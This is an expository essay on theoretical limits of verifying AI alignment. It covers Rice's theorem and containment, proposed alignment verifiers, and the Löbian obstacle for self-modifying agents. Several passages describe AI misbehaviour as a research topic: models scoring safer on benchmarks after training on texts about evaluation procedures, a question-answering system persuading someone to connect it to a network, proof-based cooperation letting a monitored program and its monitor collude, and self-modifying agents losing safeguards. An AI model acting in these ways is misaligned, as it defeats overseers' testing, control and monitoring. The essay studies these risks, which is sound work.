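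Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for a special case in which rewards and hypotheses are linear and the sets of possible choices and results are balls. Its regret after *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*, so running it for a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth.

A simpler version of the learner keeps a set of average results it considers possible. It picks the option with the best worst case in that set, tries it for many rounds and averages the results. If the average falls outside the set, the learner enlarges the set. This happens rarely enough that the learner soon does nearly as well as if it had known the hypothesis.

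They also proved that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard. Unless P = NP, a designer who wants a guarantee for every case must therefore stay close to the special case. Another option is to restrict the adversary. Kosoy and Pathak note that fast methods exist for a related kind of learning if the adversary must spread its choices out instead of concentrating on the few worst results, and if the learner has a fast way to find the best hypothesis. As with smoothed analysis, the restriction on the adversary is a reasonable assumption about the weather, but not about an opponent who can deliberately pick the worst result.

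## The claim that AI alignment cannot be verified

An AI system is a program, so every limit on checking programs also applies to AI systems. Several researchers have concluded that nobody can ever verify that a powerful AI system is safe. The best-known argument, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. Many popular accounts presented it as a proof that complex AI systems will always have unintended consequences.

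### From halting to harm

Suppose a program called *harm* could always tell whether a program *R*, given an input *D*, will harm people. To find out whether some program *T* halts on input *I*, we could then write:

```
haltharm(T, I):
    run T on I, sealed off from the world
    harm_humans()
```

The last line is a command that certainly harms people and finishes in finite time. *T* can't hurt anyone while it is sealed off, so *haltharm* harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*. *harm* would therefore solve the halting problem, as the perfect detector of file-deleting programs would, so *harm* can't exist.

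This is Rice's theorem applied to harm, and nobody disputes it. People disagree about whether it carries over from programs in general to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input and has at least one command like *harm_humans*. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". No strategy can do this in every case.

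The theorem depends heavily on the words "and allows it otherwise". Under this definition, a machine in a locked room with its power off isn't contained, because the strategy also stops the machine when it would do no harm. Most people would say that it is contained. The definition requires the control strategy to be complete (it allows all harmless behavior) as well as sound (it stops all harmful behavior), and the theorem doesn't rule out a strategy that is only sound. Alfonseca and colleagues expect any practical method to have some error rate, however small, but a sound method errs only by stopping harmless behavior.

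### Choosing which program to build

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The centre argued that developers don't have to judge arbitrary programs, because they choose which program to build. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

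Alfonseca and colleagues unintentionally give a good example of this when they compare containment to the search for "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. No general procedure can find them, but some cases can be settled. When the paper appeared, the record for one simple kind of program with five internal states was 4,098 symbols, and about 40 programs that might beat it were still unsettled. By 2024 an online collaboration had settled all of them and confirmed the record in a computer-checked proof.

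The reply is correct, but it doesn't cover every case. *Haltharm* is a single two-line program, and no procedure can tell for every input whether it will do harm. Choosing the program in advance therefore doesn't help a monitor that must allow exactly the harmless inputs as they arrive. It does help a developer who asks before release whether the program is safe on all inputs. *Haltharm* isn't, since some programs halt, so the developer can build something else.

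CSER also suggests building AI systems that don't run arbitrary programs. This is a stricter demand than it was in 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run new code. But developers can limit what that code may do, for instance by stopping it after a minute and denying it network access.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of answer. They argued that verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would need a fully general programming language to tackle epidemics or climate change. But a general language doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular program written in it. The seL4 kernel is written in C, and so are many of the libraries that Claude proved theorems about in 2026.

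### Only machines that halt

A more constructive response is to build only systems that someone can check. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with components that have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

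They assume that someone has already written a judge, a program that looks at an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation, so it always halts and the judge always has an output to examine. In principle, a verifier could run the network on every possible input, but the number of possible 100-character messages, at eight bits per character, has 241 digits. It takes less computation to attach the judge to the network and replace each rejected output with one that the judge accepts.

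This filter needs an acceptable fallback for every input. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a self-driving car on a highway has no single command that is always safe. The filter also works only if judging outputs one at a time is enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites research by Glukhov and colleagues in which individually safe answers combined to reveal harmful information.

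Agents cause another problem, which Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) discuss in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper. An agent runs a language model in a loop, so it may never halt even though each run of the model does. They suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. That makes its alignment decidable, though not necessarily quick to decide. They give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer that performed a billion steps a second would take 38 million years to reach it.

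Melo and colleagues say that a system guaranteed to halt may still be misaligned, and that a developer could use the same kind of filter to build a provably misaligned one. They also say that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

### Every finite computer at once

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that a machine being finite doesn't avoid undecidability. The argument rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a computer's memory cells and the moments at which their contents change.

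The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, we can write a statement that describes a complete record of its run, from its first step to its halt. Some finite structure fits this statement exactly when the program halts. A procedure that could tell whether any given statement fits no finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle the safety of any single finite structure, although the search may be impractically long. The objection therefore matters only if someone needs a guarantee that covers all finite structures, and it's hard to see who does. A company knows which computers its AI system runs on. Even a guarantee for every computer with up to a trillion bits of memory covers a finite number of cases, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem rules out only a procedure that handles every statement,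 so people can often still prove a particular guarantee for all sizes. For example, programmers can prove that a particular sorting program works on lists of any length.

Gumbau Mezquita demands more because a system that modifies itself might turn into any of these structures. The objection therefore depends on a second theorem, about self-modification.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule, Φ, that takes any program and returns its next version. The theorem assumes that:

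- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one;
- a program that never answers counts as unsafe, and Φ leaves it unsafe;
- what the new version computes depends only on what the old version computed, and not on how its code was written.

Under these assumptions, no procedure can determine in every case whether Φ will change a program's status from safe to unsafe or vice versa. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "Φ leaves this program's status unchanged".

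The third assumption excludes many realistic systems. If an AI improves itself by editing its code, the result will usually depend on how that code is written.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate of safety is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. A small example shows that this doesn't follow. Call a program safe if it always returns an even number, and start with one that returns 2*n* for any whole number *n*. Let Φ add 2*n* to the result of any program that returns 0 when *n* is 0, and add 1 to the result of any other program that gives an answer. The successive versions of our program return 2*n*, 4*n*, 6*n* and so on. They never stop changing, but every result is even, and one line of algebra proves it for all of them. Yet Φ satisfies the theorem's assumptions. It would make a program that always returns 2 unsafe, for example, because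 the next version would return 3.

A developer can also choose the rule for adopting new versions of a system. Suppose the system may adopt a new version only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that the version is safe. If the checker is sound, this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and warns that the system must wait for each check and give up any improvement it can't prove safe. These drawbacks could be large, but they don't make the system less safe.

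Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another. A supervisor that can fully audit a general AI must be a general AI too, so it needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work out alone whether a system is safe, but one that only checks proofs doesn't need to be a general AI. The small Rocq kernel checked Claude's 600,000-line proofs, though it couldn't have written any of them. A harder case is a system that seeks to replace the proof checker or the logic it uses.

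### The trilemma and its threshold

Earlier in 2026, Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* presented a different argument, a trilemma in which no verifier of AI alignment can be sound, complete and tractable (able to finish in polynomial time) all at once. A verifier can have any two of these properties. For example, one that approves everything is complete and tractable.

Agarwal gives two reasons for claiming that alignment cannot be verified. One is that verification is NP-hard for common neural networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. The other is that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, so it cannot establish how a system behaves on infinitely many.

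Agarwal illustrates both with a very simple family of systems. Each has one parameter, *θ*, between 0 and 1. It takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs

1 if *x* > *θ*, and 0 otherwise.

A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so *θ* must be at most 0.05. The system with *θ* = 0.04 is aligned and the one with *θ* = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06. A tester who tries a million inputs outside that range will see no difference.

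However, under Agarwal's definition, a verifier receives the system as input, including the parameter *θ*. It can therefore compare *θ* with 0.05, which takes one step and always gives the right verdict. So in the trilemma's example, a verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. The proof of the second barrier wrongly assumes that the verdict depends only on the outputs the verifier has observed.

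A tester who can't see *θ* but knows that the limit is 0.05 can still do well by trying *x* = 0.05. An output of 1 means the system is aligned, and an output of 0 means it is misaligned, unless *θ* is exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves that a tester with *n* questions can wrongly reject aligned systems across a range of *θ* at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide, or 0.05 for nine questions. But that proof sets the limit for alignment after the tester has chosen the questions, so it applies to a tester who doesn't know in advance which systems count as aligned.

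Agarwal's experiment also shows that a verifier can cover infinitely many inputs without trying any of them. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU neurons to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A checker that calculates ranges for the neurons' outputs certified this bound on smaller squares, each containing infinitely many points, that covered up to 49% of the area. It failed at 64% and above. This result mainly shows that the checker is imprecise, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear within each piece, so its lowest output there is at a corner. An exact checker could examine all the corners in well under a second.

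### What survives

The trilemma still holds for large classes of networks, but only because of the older hardness results. For ReLU networks, it depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP and concerns the worst case. As with the CAP theorem, "pick two" is too simple, because a developer can choose networks that are easy to check. Agarwal also notes that today's language models can't run every program in the strict sense that Rice's theorem requires, because their input length and numerical precision are limited.

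Großmann cites a stronger hardness result, by Bergsträßer and colleagues. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, and the result concerns an idealized version in which each attention step reads only one position in the text. Checking even simple properties of such a network is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Problems this hard provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP.

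Agarwal's second argument does apply to people who can see only a system's outputs, such as customers or an outside regulator. They can't be certain about infinitely many inputs after finitely many tests, but they can estimate an upper limit on how often the system fails. If they draw test questions at random from the questions that users will ask, 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. To show that it fails less than once in a billion uses, they would need about three billion tests.

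These figures are valid only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of systems that pass every test so far and fail on the next input, but doesn't suggest that this is likely to happen by accident. It could still happen for other reasons. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after being trained on texts describing evaluation procedures. Attackers are also a problem, because they don't choose their questions at random.

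A company with a large model's parameters has billions of numbers, not a single readable value like "*θ* = 0.04", and nobody knows how to tell from those numbers whether the model is honest. In practice the company knows little more than an outside tester does. Further research could change that, because nobody has proved that every large network must be unreadable.

### Harm without a label

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof that one particular AI system is safe. But nobody has such a proof for a system that acts in the open world, or knows how to write one. This is a better reason for pessimism than any of the theorems above.

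In the halting argument, harm is a single labeled command, but real actions don't come labeled as harmful or safe. An email that reads "open valve 3" may be routine on most days but kill someone if a worker is inside the pipe. Proving that a system never causes harm would require an exact definition of harm and a model of everything the system's actions might affect, including the people and other AI systems that will react to them.

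Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how one protein binds to another. As far as anyone knows, this is harmless. Later a new disease appears that relies on a closely related kind of binding, and the same work could now help someone make the disease worse. Whether the help was harmful depends on facts that nobody knew at the time, or that didn't yet exist.

Researchers in the Guaranteed Safe AI program accept that a proof needs such a model. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann replies that the resulting guarantee depends on the model and the specification, and that an accurate model is a lot to assume in a changing world. That is fair, but guarantees in other engineering also depend on assumptions. The proof of seL4 was worth having even though it assumed that the hardware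 worked. However, engineers know far more about processors than about how a society will react to an AI system.

Developers could instead prove a narrower property that engineers can specify exactly, such as that the system can't open a network connection. But a system that only answers questions could still persuade someone to connect it, a risk that Alfonseca and colleagues discuss. It would then have escaped even though the proof was valid.

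### What people conclude

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general systems. It proposes accepting this and running many AI agents with different goals, so that no single agent dominates. In the experiments, commercial models held ten debates on ethical topics and open models held another ten, producing 1,029 comments in all. Some participants deliberately argued for extreme positions. The open models changed their opinions much more often than the commercial ones, which the researchers took as a sign of resilience.

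Neither the theorems nor the debates support this plan very well. A group of agents running together is also a program, so if undecidability prevents anyone from guaranteeing one agent's behavior, it also prevents anyone from guaranteeing the group's. The debates measured changes in tone and opinion, not whether one agent could stop another from doing harm, and a model that extremists can easily sway may be more dangerous. Großmann also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which groups of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics.

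Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed more than forty results and concluded that 100% guarantees of safety are unobtainable but probabilistic guarantees are attainable. One reason they give, the limits of deduction, is weak because those limits still allow proofs about particular systems. The other is that we don't know the ultimate laws of the physical world, so a proof about a real machine always rests on assumptions that might be false. This is true, but it applies equally to proofs about bridges. Probabilistic guarantees also need assumptions, for example about which questions users will ask.

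In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy are more careful about individual theorems than their general conclusion suggests. They list several as unproved, or as proved only under narrow conditions. One of these is Yampolskiy's own argument that humans can't control a superior AI. The argument relies on giving self-contradictory orders, such as "disobey this order", to an AI that takes every order literally. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same proof would show that people can't control one another, or even themselves.

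Some people in AI safety suspect that the control problem is unsolvable. They argue that keeping a self-sufficient AI safe requires something that detects its effects on the world, predicts where they will lead and corrects the dangerous ones, and that some effects will be missed at every step. They compare the search for a solution to the search for a perpetual motion machine, and want the field to fund research into whether a solution exists. The theorems don't rule one out. Control can work without catching everything, as a thermostat does when it misses most of what happens in a house but keeps the rooms warm enough. Nobody has proved whether the effects missed in controlling an AI would be small enough to survive. The proposed research is still a good idea, since Lynch's experience suggests that intuitions about what is solvable are unreliable.

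Großmann thinks that nobody can verify alignment once and for all, and that safety requires continuous risk control. Großmann cites Agarwal and Alfonseca and colleagues, but acknowledges that the general hardness results concern worst cases and don't rule out success in restricted settings. Großmann mainly argues that people disagree about what an AI should do and change their minds about it, partly because of AI, and that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day.

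These are good reasons to keep monitoring AI systems after release, and would be even if Rice's theorem were false. But they don't justify Großmann's stronger claim that alignment is "not solvable". The restricted settings that Großmann sets aside include everything engineers have verified so far, from flight software to the 123 libraries, and nobody has shown how far engineers can extend these settings.

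## Systems that must trust their own reasoning: Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A proof checker is only as reliable as the logic it uses. Engineers who install a checker can judge its logic themselves, but an AI system that replaces its own checker, or builds a successor with a new one, would have to judge the new checker's logic without them. Mathematicians faced a similar problem in the 1920s, when they disagreed about whether to accept proofs that treat infinite collections as finished objects.

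The German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics once and for all". His plan of 1921, which Zach (2005) describes in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, was to write classical mathematics as a formal system, with axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Mathematicians would then prove that the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. This proof could use only "finitary" methods, which deal with concrete symbols and which Hilbert considered beyond doubt. For example, if we write 2 as 11 and 3 as 111, anyone can see that 11 followed by 111 makes the same row of strokes as 111 followed by 11.

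A consistency proof would have justified infinite methods, because a consistent system that can do ordinary sums never gets one wrong. If a proof about infinite sets led to the false result 2 + 3 = 6, the system would contradict itself, since it could also prove by ordinary addition that 2 + 3 is not 6.

### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. It applies to any formal system *F* that meets three conditions:

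- *F* is consistent.
- A machine could check whether something is an axiom of *F* and whether a step follows its rules.
- *F* contains a certain amount of arithmetic, including both addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

Every such system leaves some statement about whole numbers neither proved nor refuted. (Gödel's own version assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

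Gödel constructed a statement *G* about whole numbers that is true exactly when *F* does not prove *G*. If *F* proved *G*, it would also prove that *G* has a proof, because checking a proof is only a calculation. That amounts to proving the negation of *G*, so *F* would prove both *G* and its negation. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*.

The second theorem is that *F* cannot prove its own consistency. The argument in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out inside *F*, so *F* proves "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". If *F* also proved its own consistency, it would prove *G*, which a consistent *F* can't do.

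This ruled out Hilbert's plan because the finitary methods of the time all fit inside ordinary formal systems. If mathematics as a whole can't prove its own consistency, a small part of it can't prove the consistency of the whole either. John von Neumann, who was in the audience at Königsberg, was lecturing on Hilbert's plan in Berlin that autumn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory*, he interrupted the course to explain Gödel's results.

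Some useful systems don't meet the conditions of Gödel's theorems. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication can prove or disprove every statement in its language, and so can Euclidean geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns that the first theorem doesn't show that there are truths no system can prove, since a statement that one system can't prove may be provable in another.

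The second theorem has a further premise about what "provable" means. Under Rosser's modified definition, a proof of a statement counts only if no earlier proof in a fixed list of all proofs refutes that statement. *F* can easily prove that 0 = 1 is not "provable" in this sense. But this doesn't show whether *F* contains a contradiction, because the definition excludes the proofs that would reveal one.

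Even an ordinary proof in *F* of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency.

### What logicians kept of Hilbert's aim

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the standard axioms of arithmetic consistent, using a principle that those axioms can't prove. Ordinary induction is equivalent to the fact that every decreasing sequence of whole numbers must end. Gentzen assumed that decreasing sequences in a much longer ordering must end too.

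The loop that TERMINATOR had to check, in which *y* could jump whenever *x* fell, shows how such orderings work. If we compare pairs (*x*, *y*) by *x* first, each pass lowers the pair, and pairs can't fall forever. Neither can triples or longer lists, and Gentzen's ordering extends far beyond these, up to a point called ε₀. In the usual version of the argument, every proof in arithmetic has a place in this ordering, and from any proof of a contradiction we could construct a lower one. Repeating this would give an endless descent, which is impossible, so no proof of a contradiction exists.

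Gentzen thus proved consistency by giving up the restriction to finitary methods. He called the stronger principle "indisputable", and the rest of the proof is finitary, but anyone who doubts the principle has no reason to accept the conclusion.

Another response was to prove that one system is consistent if another is. In 1932–33 Gödel and Gentzen independently translated classical arithmetic into intuitionistic arithmetic, which accepts a proof that a number exists only if the proof shows how to find it. The translation would turn any contradiction in classical arithmetic into one in intuitionistic arithmetic. It is finitary, as Hilbert wanted, but it doesn't show that intuitionistic arithmetic is consistent.

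Other logicians kept the finitary standard and applied it to less of mathematics. In reverse mathematics, Harvey Friedman, Stephen Simpson and others work out which axioms a given theorem needs. One fairly weak system proves the Hahn–Banach theorem, a central result of modern analysis. Yet whenever this system proves that every number *x* has a matching number *y*, and the match is easy to check, there is also a finitary proof of the same statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* reports that Solomon Feferman used related results to argue that most, if not all, of the mathematics that scientists need can be justified in this way. Nobody has found even a consistency proof like Gentzen's for the full theory of the real numbers.

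### Löb's theorem

People who rely on a system want more than consistency. They want it to be sound, so that whatever it proves is true. For a single statement *S*, this means:

if *F* proves *S*, then *S*.

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that *F* can prove this sentence only if *F* already proves *S*.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose *F* proves "if *F* proves *S*, then *S*", and let *F*′ be *F* with the negation of *S* added as an axiom. Since *F*′ proves that *S* is false, it also proves that *F* does not prove *S*. But if *F* does not prove *S*, then *F*′ is consistent. *F*′ can prove this as well, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, *F*′ must be inconsistent. The negation of *S* therefore contradicts *F*, so *F* proves *S*.

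### An agent that builds its successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem this creates for an AI system that acts only on proofs. The problem is now known as the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent, A1, controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is that the town below stays dry. It takes an action only if a formal system *T* proves that the action keeps the town dry. A1 could build a faster agent, A2, with the same goal, the same rule and the same system *T*. It can't predict what A2 will do, since it would then have no need for A2. It has to reason in general terms:

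1. A2 takes an action only if *T* proves that the action keeps the town dry.
2. If *T* proves that an action keeps the town dry, then the action keeps the town dry.
3. So whatever A2 does, the town stays dry.

A1 can establish the first step by reading A2's code. The second step has the form that Löb's theorem covers, so *T* proves it only for actions that *T* already proves safe. For example, *T* may well prove that opening every gate during a storm would flood the town. But *T* can't prove that no proof of the opposite exists, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. A1 therefore can't rule out that A2 will find a proof that opening every gate keeps the town dry.

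A1 can't approve A2 even though the two reason in exactly the same way. For the same reason, A1 can't approve leaving itself switched on until tomorrow.

One might give A1 a stronger system than A2. Let T₀ be the original system, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. That last agent can't approve a successor that also uses T₀. Starting at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ allows more generations, but the chain still ends. Each generation also has fewer axioms than the one before, which is strange for agents that are meant to improve themselves.

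The problem remains even if A1 starts with a system above all the numbered ones, whose axioms state that every numbered system is sound. A1 must still pick a particular number for its successor, and only finitely many steps remain from there. Gentzen's proof relies on the fact that descents of this kind always end, and the same fact means that the agent's chain of successors must end.

### Ways round that keep proof

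The simplest workaround, proposed in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), is to let the successor reason but not act. In the dam example, A2 would search for proofs and hand them to A1, which would check each one and move the gates itself. A1 then never has to prove that all of A2's conclusions are true. The paper also suggests that a self-modifying machine could have parts of its code that it may not rewrite. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this line of research, similarly preferred to study systems with a "fixed meta level", a part that stays the same while the rest becomes very powerful.

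People already do this when they have Claude write proofs and the Rocq kernel check them. They trust the kernel because they have examined and used it for years, not because it has proved itself sound. When Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues verified a version of Rocq's checker inside Rocq, they had to assume a property of its logic that Gödel's theorem prevents Rocq from proving. The drawback of a fixed checker is that the system can't improve it.

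Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes a cleverer workaround, parametric polymorphism, which lets A2 act by itself. It adds a symbol, κ, to the system *T* for a whole number that no axiom specifies. It also adds a weakened form of the missing principle: if *T* proves a statement about κ, and κ is above zero, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

Suppose each agent takes an action only if *T* proves that the town will stay dry for the next κ days. A1 knows that A2 will follow this rule tomorrow. A1 can conclude from the weakened principle that the town will stay dry for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If A1 can also prove that today is safe, it has proved the κ dry days that its own rule requires. So A1 can approve A2, and A2 can approve a successor of the same kind, without any agent's system being weaker than the last.

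This gets round Löb's theorem because the principle does not include the claim that what *T* proves about κ is true of κ itself. The proofs are still reliable, since each holds whatever number κ stands for. An engineer outside the system can therefore conclude that the town stays dry forever, though the agents can't prove this themselves. The method suits safety properties, which can be guaranteed day by day, better than liveness properties. For example, the agents can't prove that a plan to finish a new dam in ten days will succeed within κ days, because κ might be three.

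Of the proposals for agents that act independently, this one comes closest to the original aim of proving each self-modification safe, but it still requires the axioms to describe the world correctly.

### Confidence instead of proof

Other proposals replace proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls a "loophole" in a theorem by Alfred Tarski. Tarski had shown that no formula in the language of arithmetic can distinguish all the true statements of arithmetic from the false ones. Such a formula would let us write a statement that is true exactly when it is not true.

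Christiano and colleagues replaced truth with probabilities. Their function *P* assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about *P*. Whenever *P*(*S*) is strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, *P* assigns probability 1 to the sentence "*P*(*S*) is strictly between *a* and *b*".

Now take a sentence *L* that is true exactly when *P*(*L*) is below 0.5. If *P*(*L*) were 0.3, *P* would give probability 1 to "*P*(*L*) is below 0.5" and so to *L*, a contradiction. If it were 0.7, *P* would give *L* probability 0, also a contradiction. The same argument rules out every value except 0.5. *P* then gives probability 1 to "*P*(*L*) is between 0.499 and 0.501", and to any narrower range around 0.5, but not to "*P*(*L*) is exactly 0.5".

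This result has two large drawbacks for an AI designer. First, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains, the proof shows that such probabilities exist but not how to compute them. Second, although *P* follows the rule about its own probabilities, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that *P* must give probability zero to the combined claim that it is coherent and follows a rule of this kind. So *P* can describe itself almost perfectly but can't give A1 the general trust it needs.

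In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a market in which aיprice of 0.8 for a statement means a probability of 80%. The traders are all the reasonably fast programs that bet against these prices. The algorithm sets each day's prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices therefore can't keep being wrong in a way that a fast program could detect, because some trader would make unlimited profits by betting against them.

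One consequence is a form of self-trust. Roughly, the algorithm's present probability for *S*, conditional on its future probability for *S* being above 0.9, is at least about 0.9. It also comes to assign high probability to the claim that its axioms produce no contradiction in proofs up to any length it can compute. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the algorithm never proves the axioms consistent. But these guarantees cover only the algorithm's probabilities, not its actions, and they hold only in the long run, with no set time by which they take effect. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

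*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a related kind of system might also trust itself. It would estimate quantities from incomplete arguments and revise its estimates when it found better arguments. If it learned that a good argument for a higher estimate exists, it could raise the estimate before finding the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, but nobody had built such an estimator when the paper appeared.

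A logic of belief can also avoid Löb's theorem without probabilities. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) drops the assumption that agents always know what they know. Dropping it is realistic for people, but less so for A1, which can keep a list of everything it has proved.

### From beliefs to choices

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied choices directly in *Understanding Trust*. Their agents maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the results. An agent "trusts" its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self.

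The proof takes a few lines for an agent that chooses its whole plan in advance. Any plan that includes self-modification leads to the same outward behavior as some plan that doesn't. If only outward behavior affects the results, the agent has no reason to prefer the self-modifying plan. But powerful agents can't work out every decision in advance, so Demski and colleagues also considered agents that decide one step at a time.

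These agents can undermine their own earlier choices. Suppose an agent has to press a green or a red button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it then thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it presses red, even if it actually pressed green. An agent that foresaw this would want to modify itself. The theorem for such agents assumes that these situations don't occur, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try to replace the assumption with more realistic ones.

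Even the stronger theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to change itself, so it might be indifferent between keeping a safeguard and removing it. The theorem also applies whether or not the agent's goals are good, so an agent with harmful goals would preserve those too.

### Proofs that make themselves true

Löb's theorem can also help AI systems cooperate. Suppose two programs can each cooperate or cheat, and each can read the other's code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, and otherwise cheats. If a proof existed that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. Arithmetic proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the result as a proof of concept for programs that are transparent to one another.

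Real programs can't search forever, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two copies of a program that searches for proofs of up to *k* symbols still cooperate if *k* is large enough, so limiting the length of proofs doesn't easily avoid Löb's theorem. The cooperation may be unwelcome, for instance if one program is supposed to monitor the other.

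*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a related danger. A system that can prove "if I accept this claim, it will be true" will end up accepting the claim. An attacker could exploit this with a claim such as "this system will approve the loan". The danger is limited to claims that acceptance makes true, so it doesn't extend to a claim such as "A2 is harmless".

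### Real systems do not act on proofs

An obvious objection to applying these theorems to today's AI systems is that they choose their actions without proving anything. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving the change worthwhile, but the self-improving systems people have built rely on tests instead. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns et al., 2025), an agent edited its own code, and its score on a set of programming tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

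*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that an agent's proofs about the world are no more certain than statistics, because they depend on assumptions about how likely various environments are and how reliable the agent's memory is. This is true of predictions about floods but less so of claims about code, since A1 could prove that A2's program contains the same safeguard as its own without knowing anything about the weather.

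Researchers who work on the obstacle reply that small risks add up when a system modifies itself many times. If each change has a 0.1% chance of destroying a safeguard, the safeguard has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand changes. For a 99% chance of surviving a million changes, the risk per change must be about one in 100 million. Showing by random testing that the risk is this low would take about 300 million tests without a failure. A benchmark score like that of Robeyns and colleagues doesn't measure this risk, since an agent can get better at programming while losing a safeguard.

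This is a good argument for wanting proofs about safeguards, but it doesn't show that an AI system must prove its own logic sound. Recent work on language models requires less. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle prevents full certification of a successor and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses undecidability to study limits on checking whether a proposed change is an improvement.

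Trust for a limited period may be enough if people inspect the system when the period ends. The 37% figure assumes that nobody ever repairs a lost safeguard. If engineers check the system after every ten changes, the chance of losing the safeguard between two checks is about 1%, and if they notice the loss, they can undo it by restoring the previous version.

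## Combining many people's preferences: Arrow's theorem in voting and in AI training

The agents that ran the dam all had the same goal, but most AI systems serve people who want different things. Combining their preferences is hard even if everyone is honest and knows what they want.

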